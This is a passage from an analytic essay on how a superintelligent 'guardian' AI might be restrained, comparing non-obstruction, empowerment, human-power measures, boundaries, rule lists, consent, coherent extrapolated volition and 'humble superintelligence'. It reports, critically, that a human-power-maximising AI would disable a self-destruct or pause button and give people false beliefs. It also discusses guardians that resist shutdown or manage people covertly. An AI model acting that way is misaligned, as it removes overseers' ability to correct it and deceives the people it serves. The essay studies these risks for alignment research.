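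Secrecy might not even keep people careful. Suppose that one virus experiment in a hundred would cause a leak, but a hidden guardian prevents every leak. After 1,000 experiments without a leak, researchers could reasonably conclude that the risk was below about 0.3% per experiment. They might then relax their precautions because of a safety record that the guardian had created.

If people knew about the guardian, they would at least know why there had been no leaks, but they might take more risks because of its protection. If it stopped 99% of leaks and laboratories responded by running a hundred times as many equally risky experiments, the expected number of leaks would be the same as before. *Free to Optimize* has little evidence about how strongly people react to this kind of protection. Its main example is that some children with large trust funds never become strong, and it grants that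 this depends partly on their genes.

The greater danger may be that people expect too much of the guardian. If it protects only the species, it would allow a leak that killed a hundred million people. A public that expected more general protection might by then have closed the hospitals and laboratories needed to respond. A guardian that people know about should therefore make very clear what it will not prevent. People would then have a reason to stay careful about harms too small for it to act on, though attackers would also learn how much harm it would tolerate. Being open about these limits wouldn't end the domination, but people would at least know about the power they lived under and could argue about whether to accept it.

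## Defining restraint by people's options, consent or considered wishes

A guardian that is open about its limits needs limits that people can recognise in their own lives. Impact measures don't provide such limits. They compare whole worlds using the probabilities of a billion coarse variables, and nobody notices changes in those. Some writers have instead defined restraint by what an AI leaves to people: the ability to pursue their own goals, control over what enters their bodies and homes, or the final say on how much the AI should do.

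### Non-obstruction

The AI researcher Alex Turner, who led the work on attainable utility preservation, has proposed a condition called non-obstruction. An AI meets it if switching the AI on makes people no worse at achieving any goal in some set G:

V(P, on) ≥ V(P, off) for every goal P in G

V(P, on) is how well people could expect to do with the AI on if P were their goal and they pursued it as well as they actually can. V(P, off) is the same with the AI off.

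Turner uses many goals because nobody can state exactly what people want. If an AI leaves a wide range of goals within reach, people can still steer towards what they care about even if its makers get some details wrong. The condition also counts some manipulation as obstruction. If you ask an AI which shoes to buy, and you would end up with blue ones whatever your taste had been, the AI has obstructed nearly every taste in shoes. Obstruction can range from almost none, as with a calculator, to almost total, as with an AI that turns the planet into paperclips.

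The condition compares abilities instead of worlds, but it still depends on what would happen with the AI off. When a comet is on the way, the condition therefore has the same fault as the inaction baselines, and even a guardian that killed everyone itself might pass. Turner recognises this problem and suggests comparing what people could achieve over a limited time, such as a month. A guardian that killed people this month would then fail, while one that quietly nudged a distant comet would pass.

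The set G is more problematic. Suppose Nora wants a quiet life, Leo wants to build a rival AI and Max wants to end all life. Without the guardian, Leo has a 30% chance of success, and a third of such rivals would kill everything. Max has a separate 5% chance of killing everything. If life goes on, Nora has a 90% chance of living quietly. The guardian blocks Leo and Max completely and leaves everyone else alone.

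| Goal | Chance with the guardian off | Chance with it on | No worse off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora: a quiet life | 77% | 90% | Yes |
| Leo: a rival AI | 30% | 0% | No |
| Max: the end of all life | 14.5% | 0% | No |

Max's chance with the guardian off is higher than 5% because the rival AI Leo wants might do the job for him. The guardian passes only if the designer removes both Leo's and Max's goals from G. Turner expects to leave out some goals, since switching on any AI obstructs the goal that nobody ever does. Few people would object to removing Max's goal. But Leo may have a decent reason for wanting a rival AI, such as having a sick daughter or distrusting the guardian. If he only wants an AI that can cure diseases, the guardian could let him build one and audit it, but it has to stop him if he wants one that it can't overrule.

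The designer could exclude every goal whose pursuit would push the risk to the protected set above the threshold. This is attractive because the designer doesn't have to judge which lives are good. But it would also exclude the goals of some well-intentioned virologists, and a guardian that must keep the yearly risk below 1 in 100 million might have to exclude many goals that involve ordinary chemistry.

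Replacing "every goal" with an average doesn't avoid the choice. If the three goals count equally, the guardian fails, because turning it on lowers the average chance of success from about 40% to 30%. It passes only if Nora's goal has at least 63% of the weight. In a real population nearly everyone is more like Nora than Max, so a guardian would easily pass if the designer weighted each goal by the number of people who hold it. But a guardian could then also pass if it ruined a small religious sect's chances of achieving its goals, provided everybody else gained a little. The strict "every goal" version protects the sect for the same reason that it protects Max.

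Under the strict version, even a rescue can count as obstruction. A man who would have inherited his uncle's farm after an epidemic is worse off if the guardian stops the epidemic. Turner would tolerate small losses, but that allowance wouldn't cover the loss of a farm.

An AI that people can correct is more likely to be non-obstructive, because they can stop it when it gets in their way. If a guardian has to resist shutdown, people lose most of that protection, so its designer has to choose a good G before launch.

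### Empowerment

Another approach measures how much people can determine what happens, without listing their goals. Researchers call this empowerment, and define it for a person in state s as:

E(s) = max over p(A) of I(A; S_T | s)

A is a sequence of the person's actions, S_T is the state of the world T steps later, and p(A) is a way of choosing among the sequences. I is mutual information, which measures how much an observer could learn about the later state from the actions. In a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes the person can choose. A prisoner who can reach 4 squares has 2 bits of empowerment, and opening a door to 60 more squares raises this to 6 bits.

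*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) tested the idea on a simulated person surrounded by heavy blocks. An assistant could move the blocks but didn't know where the person wanted to go. In 100 trials with the person at the centre of the grid, an assistant that maximised the person's empowerment helped them reach their goal every time. An assistant that tried to infer the goal also succeeded every time if it had only two candidates and one was correct. If it treated every square as a possible goal, it succeeded in 50% of trials. Sometimes it put a block on the goal, and the person then waited beside the block and gave it no further clues. The empowerment-maximising assistant took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.57 for the assistant with two candidate goals.

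The team also asked 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a difficult video game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. Each person played 50 rounds with each of two AI copilots. Both copilots got reward for successful landings but couldn't see the flags. One also got a small bonus that grew with the spread of positions the lander reached in 10 random continuations, a rough substitute for empowerment. People landed successfully in 33% of rounds with this copilot and 17% with the other.

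When the bonus was too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. Hovering keeps every landing site available, but the player wants to land on one. A guardian that maximised humanity's options might similarly discourage people from doing anything final, such as having a child or signing a permanent treaty.

Du and colleagues' measure depends on what people could do with their actions, even if they never would. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, instead use "effective empowerment", which is based on how people actually behave:

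E = expected value of Σ γᵗ I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ)

Here aₜ is the person's action at time t, s⁺ is a randomly chosen later state, and γ is a number below 1 that gives less weight to the distant future. The assistant did better than earlier methods that also didn't know the person's goal, in both the block world and Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. Its advantage in the block world grew with the number of obstacles.

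*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* also proves that raising effective empowerment raises a guaranteed minimum for how well people do on average. The proof assumes that people's possible goals are spread evenly over all states of the world, so a state in which everything is dead counts as much as any other. This assumption is harmless in a cooking game, but in the guardian's case it gives Max's goal far more weight than it has among real people.

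*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies empowerment to writing code. A language model estimates how predictable each possible continuation of a person's text is, and the assistant learns to write only the longest stretch that is predictable enough. The person then makes the important design decisions without having to type the routine parts. This is close to what most people mean by unobtrusive help. A guardian with a similar rule could deflect comets, because it is easy to predict that people would want that, and leave less predictable decisions to them. It would still need to predict what billions of people would choose.

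### Whose power counts

Empowering one person can take power away from another. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, put a user, a bystander and an assistant in small grids with movable boxes. The assistant learned to maximise the user's empowerment and ignored the bystander's. The researchers generated 100 layouts for each of four sets of assistant abilities, and used an assistant that acted at random for comparison. The trained assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on its abilities. An assistant that inferred the user's goal did so in 49% to 96%. The 96% came from an assistant that could freeze the bystander for three steps, probably because it treated the bystander's movements as noise.

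Some of the harm came from neglect. In one layout the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant left them there because the user never needed to go to that corner. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, an assistant that maximised the sum of both people's empowerment increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, though the user reached fewer goals. A guardian would serve everybody, but it could still treat anyone left out of the sum, such as whales or people not yet born, as a bystander.

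A plain sum also lets large gains for the powerful outweigh the loss of somebody else's last choice. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, designed a measure to prevent this, and Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derived a revised version from a list of axioms. With their preferred setting, one person's power is:

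power of person h = log₂ Σ C(g)²

The sum runs over every goal g that the person might have, and C(g) is the chance of reaching it, reduced for delay. Squaring C(g) gives more weight to goals the person can reach reliably. For example, a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power, while one who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible results in all, has none, because 4 × (1/2)² = 1 and the logarithm of 1 is 0.

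They then combine everyone's power:

total power = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × power of person h)

The number ξ determines how strongly the total protects the people with the least power. Suppose everyone has 1 bit of power, and an AI takes away one person's last choice. At ξ = 1, no gain to one other person can make up for this loss, but large gains to two others can. For the loss to outweigh any gain to everyone else alive, ξ would have to be about 33, because 2³³ is roughly 8.6 billion. Axioms can narrow the shape of the formula, but someone still has to choose ξ.

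In the 2025 experiment, a locked door separated a simulated person from part of a grid. In all five training runs, a robot that didn't know the person's goal learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. The researchers never told it to move aside, but standing in the doorway would have left the person with less power.

The 2026 paper has no experiments, but it predicts how such an AI would behave in simple situations. The AI would limit the options it offers, since people make more mistakes when they have too many, and it would sometimes ask people to confirm an instruction. If people give the wrong instruction 10% of the time and lose a little by waiting, one request for confirmation raises their chance of success, discounted for delay, from 0.89 to 0.96. A second request lowers it slightly.

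Other predictions are less reassuring. The AI would usually let people pause it but would disable a button that destroyed it, since people would then lose its help forever. If people depended on the AI heavily, it might disable the pause button too. It might also give people false beliefs about each other where those beliefs made cooperation easier. Heitzig and Potham aren't sure whether such effects are undesirable, because they occur only when they increase total human power. Many people would still call them interference.

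This measure handles Max better than non-obstruction does. The designer doesn't have to exclude his goal, because giving him the means to kill everyone would put everyone else's future power at risk. But an AI that maximises human power isn't restrained. It would have a strong reason to cure ageing, because that would give people many more years to reach their goals.

A designer who wants restraint could require that people's long-term power never fall below its starting level, an option Heitzig and Potham mention but warn may be impossible to satisfy. A guardian could then look for the plan that takes the least power from people while keeping the protected set safe. Even that wouldn't clearly favour warning people about an asteroid over deflecting it secretly, since a warning lets them decide what to do but leaves them to pay for the rockets.

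### Boundaries

Most people object more to a stranger in their bedroom than to losing an option they would never have used. The AI researcher Andrew Critch builds on this kind of reaction in his work on boundaries, which he began publishing in 2022. He uses "boundary" to mean whatever roughly separates the inside of a living system from the rest of the world, such as a cell's membrane, a person's skin, a family's fence or a country's border.

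Critch divides the world into the inside V, the surroundings E and the two parts of the boundary between them. The system acts through A, which for a person includes muscles and voice, and takes things in through P, which includes eyes, ears and skin. He measures how far the surroundings get in without going through the boundary:

infiltration = I(V′, A′; E | V, A, P)

The primes mark the next moment. Infiltration is zero if knowing about the surroundings doesn't help you predict what the person will think or do next, once you know the state of the person and the boundary. A spoken argument causes no infiltration because it gets in through the ears, but an implant that a guardian controlled by radio would cause a lot.

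A definition like this needs no theory of what makes a life go well. It also comes closer than rights or irreversibility to dividing threats the way many people want. Comets, plagues and laboratory viruses intrude from outside, while ageing mostly happens inside the body. A guardian that acted only against intrusions would stop the comet and leave ageing to people. None of the principles for dividing threats in the earlier section achieved this. The threshold still matters, because a common cold is also an intrusion. Famine is a harder case, because starving people die without anything entering their bodies.

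The formula also has a technical problem, because its result depends on how long a "moment" is. A bullet gets well inside the body in a thousandth of a second, so it counts as infiltration if a moment is that long. If a moment is only a millionth of a second, the bullet is still in the skin and appears to arrive through the proper channel.

A bigger problem for a guardian is that harmful influence can also come through the proper channel. A single well-judged email that changes a country's politics reaches its readers through their eyes, so it would score zero unless the designer found a way to separate manipulation from honest persuasion. Boundaries can also conflict, as when the guardian may have to break into a laboratory to keep a virus from infecting eight billion people. Almost anyone would allow that, but the measure alone doesn't determine which boundary the guardian should cross.

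### A short list of violations

Boundaries also influenced David Dalrymple, who researches AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. In 2022 he proposed the deontic sufficiency hypothesis, which claims that there is a list of violations, short and clear enough for people to understand, whose near-absence would very probably mean a future without existential catastrophe. It also claims that an AI could feasibly keep violations that rare.

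Dalrymple says the list would require more than "don't kill everyone" but less than everything humanity's extrapolated volition would endorse. If the hypothesis is right, designers could make AI safe without first solving ethics. Boundaries were one of his main reasons for optimism, because many of the worst things an AI could do to people involve breaking into something.

Nobody has yet produced a list of rules that critics accept as sufficient. A critic can attack any proposed list by describing a catastrophe that breaks none of its rules. For example, AIs might buy nearly all the world's land in voluntary sales, or persuade everyone through ordinary conversation to stop having children. Adding a rule against each such outcome brings the list closer to a full description of a good future.

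As with rights, the designer also has to decide whether the list covers only the guardian's own conduct or everybody's. If it covers everybody's, it must make exceptions for policing, or the guardian will commit violations when it polices the world. The hypothesis could still be true with such exceptions, since it requires only that a suitable list exist.

### Asking people

Perhaps people's own answers could replace a list of what matters to them. You can respect a neighbour's wish that you stay out of her garden without knowing what gardens contribute to a good life. A doctor can accept a patient's refusal of an operation even if she thinks it is a mistake. On this view, respecting people's preferences doesn't require a full theory of their good, because people supply the relevant part themselves and can change their minds.

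This seems right when a decision affects one person. But most of a guardian's decisions affect everyone, and unanimous consent would be impossible to get. If each of 8.2 billion people had a 99.9999% chance of agreeing to deflect a comet, about 8,200 would refuse. Somebody has to decide how much agreement is enough, whether silence counts as a yes, and who answers for small children. Answering these questions requires some values, though far fewer than a complete account of a good life.

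People's answers also depend on what the guardian tells them. If it can foresee which explanation will lead to which vote, holding a vote doesn't remove its influence. A fixed procedure for explaining the plan would help, such as having critics write half of the explanation.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

People might also refuse something they would welcome if they understood it better. Under coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky described in 2004, the AI would act on what people would want if they had that understanding, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. It would act only where the resulting wishes agree.

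As a precaution, Yudkowsky thought the proposal should let people's wishes block an action more easily than cause one, and should require more agreement for plans that steer humanity towards a narrower range of futures. Offering an anti-ageing drug to anyone who asks would therefore need less agreement than giving it to everybody.

An AI that follows coherent extrapolated volition could act only as a guardian, but its designer could not insist on that restraint. If people would on reflection want only protection from extinction, the AI would provide just that. If they would also want it to end poverty and ageing, or to redesign their cities, it would do those things too.

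The procedure doesn't need anyone to remove goals from a set. With more knowledge, Leo might stop wanting a rival, and Max might turn out to have been ill. If Max still wanted everyone dead, his wish would conflict with nearly everybody else's, so the AI wouldn't act on it. Whether his wish could also block a rescue depends on how much disagreement the designer allows before the AI must drop a plan.

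Under Yudkowsky's proposal, the designer writes down very little about what is good, but the machine needs a deeper understanding of people than in any other design in this section because it would have to predict how billions of people would change their minds. The designer still has to say whose wishes count and what "knew more" means. For example, someone who learned economics before moral philosophy might reach different conclusions from someone who learned them in the opposite order.

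### Humble superintelligence

A superintelligence could also hold back because it takes seriously that it might be wrong. In *Humble Superintelligence*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) argues that superintelligence carries a significant risk of human extinction, and that designers could reduce this risk by making the AI humble, cautious and multilateral.

He uses "humility" to mean openness to evidence and respect for people who disagree. A professor who knows far more about Kant than any undergraduate can still allow that a student may be right about some passage. Imagining an expert who shares the student's view helps the professor do this, and a superintelligence could likewise imagine another superintelligence that disagrees with it. A cautious AI would take a small step, wait to see how people react, and then reassess. It would often refrain from doing what it thought best because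 that would be disruptive. A multilateral AI would seek the approval of people, and of other superintelligences with different designs, without manipulating them.

Schwitzgebel argues for caution on the grounds that the usual theories of rational choice would have each person decide for the whole world. If one person can carry out an action alone, a single dissenter can go ahead even when 99% of people think it is a mistake. The danger grows with the number of deciders. If 200 AIs each had an independent 1% chance of wrongly concluding that some drastic step was for the best, there would be about an 87% chance that at least one would take it.

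He finds one precedent in Edmund Burke, who responded to the French Revolution by defending slow change to institutions that had proved themselves over time. Another is ancient Daoism, which, as he interprets it, values the patterns of the world for their own sake, including life and death. A Daoist superintelligence might regard people as a nature lover regards wild animals, and let nature take its course even when that is painful.

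That last picture closely resembles a guardian, and it drew the main objection. Jared Harris, a commenter, thought it could lead to preserving natural beauty against the wishes of weaker beings, or to managing people invisibly. Schwitzgebel was inclined to agree. A later comment added that people who regard wild animals this way also feel entitled to manage them. Harris preferred the professor's kind of humility because it involves a real exchange with the people affected.

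Humility in this sense is a disposition rather than a rule, so a designer can't use it to determine exactly when the guardian should act. It works best when there is time to talk. If a laboratory will release a virus in an hour, everyone may die while the guardian consults and takes small steps. Acting multilaterally also conflicts with blocking rivals, because a guardian that must stay far ahead of every other AI can ask the others for advice, but none of them can overrule it.

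### Who supplies the values

| Definition | What someone has to settle | Who supplies the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Non-obstruction | Which goals count | The designer |
| Human power | Possible goals, how people behave, how far to protect the weakest | The designer, with data about people in general |
| Boundaries | What has a boundary, and which boundary gives way | The designer |
| Short list of violations | Every item on the list, and any exceptions | Whoever writes the list |
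| Consent | Whose refusal counts, and what silence means | The designer, then the people asked |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | How to idealise people's wishes, and whose | The designer, then humanity as the AI models it |
| Humble superintelligence | Whom to consult, and how long to wait | The AI's training, then those it consults |

Boundaries probably require the least knowledge of human values. A designer has to know roughly where people and their homes begin and end, but not what people want to do within those boundaries. Non-obstruction requires slightly more, because the designer has to judge which goals are too dangerous to protect. With measures of human power, the designer also has to decide how to trade one person's power against another's.

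Even when a definition of restraint requires the designer to specify few values, it can require the machine to make difficult judgments. A machine that relies on consent has to recognise a free and informed answer, and one that follows coherent extrapolated volition has to know what people would say after changes none of them has been through. A designer who is unsure about human values can leave those questions to the machine, but only by trusting it to understand people very well.

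These definitions also differ in how easily outsiders can find a mistake. Anyone can read a list of forbidden violations and describe a disaster it would allow. Coherent extrapolated volition would be harder to check this way, because the only detailed account of what humanity would want on reflection would come from the machine acting on it.
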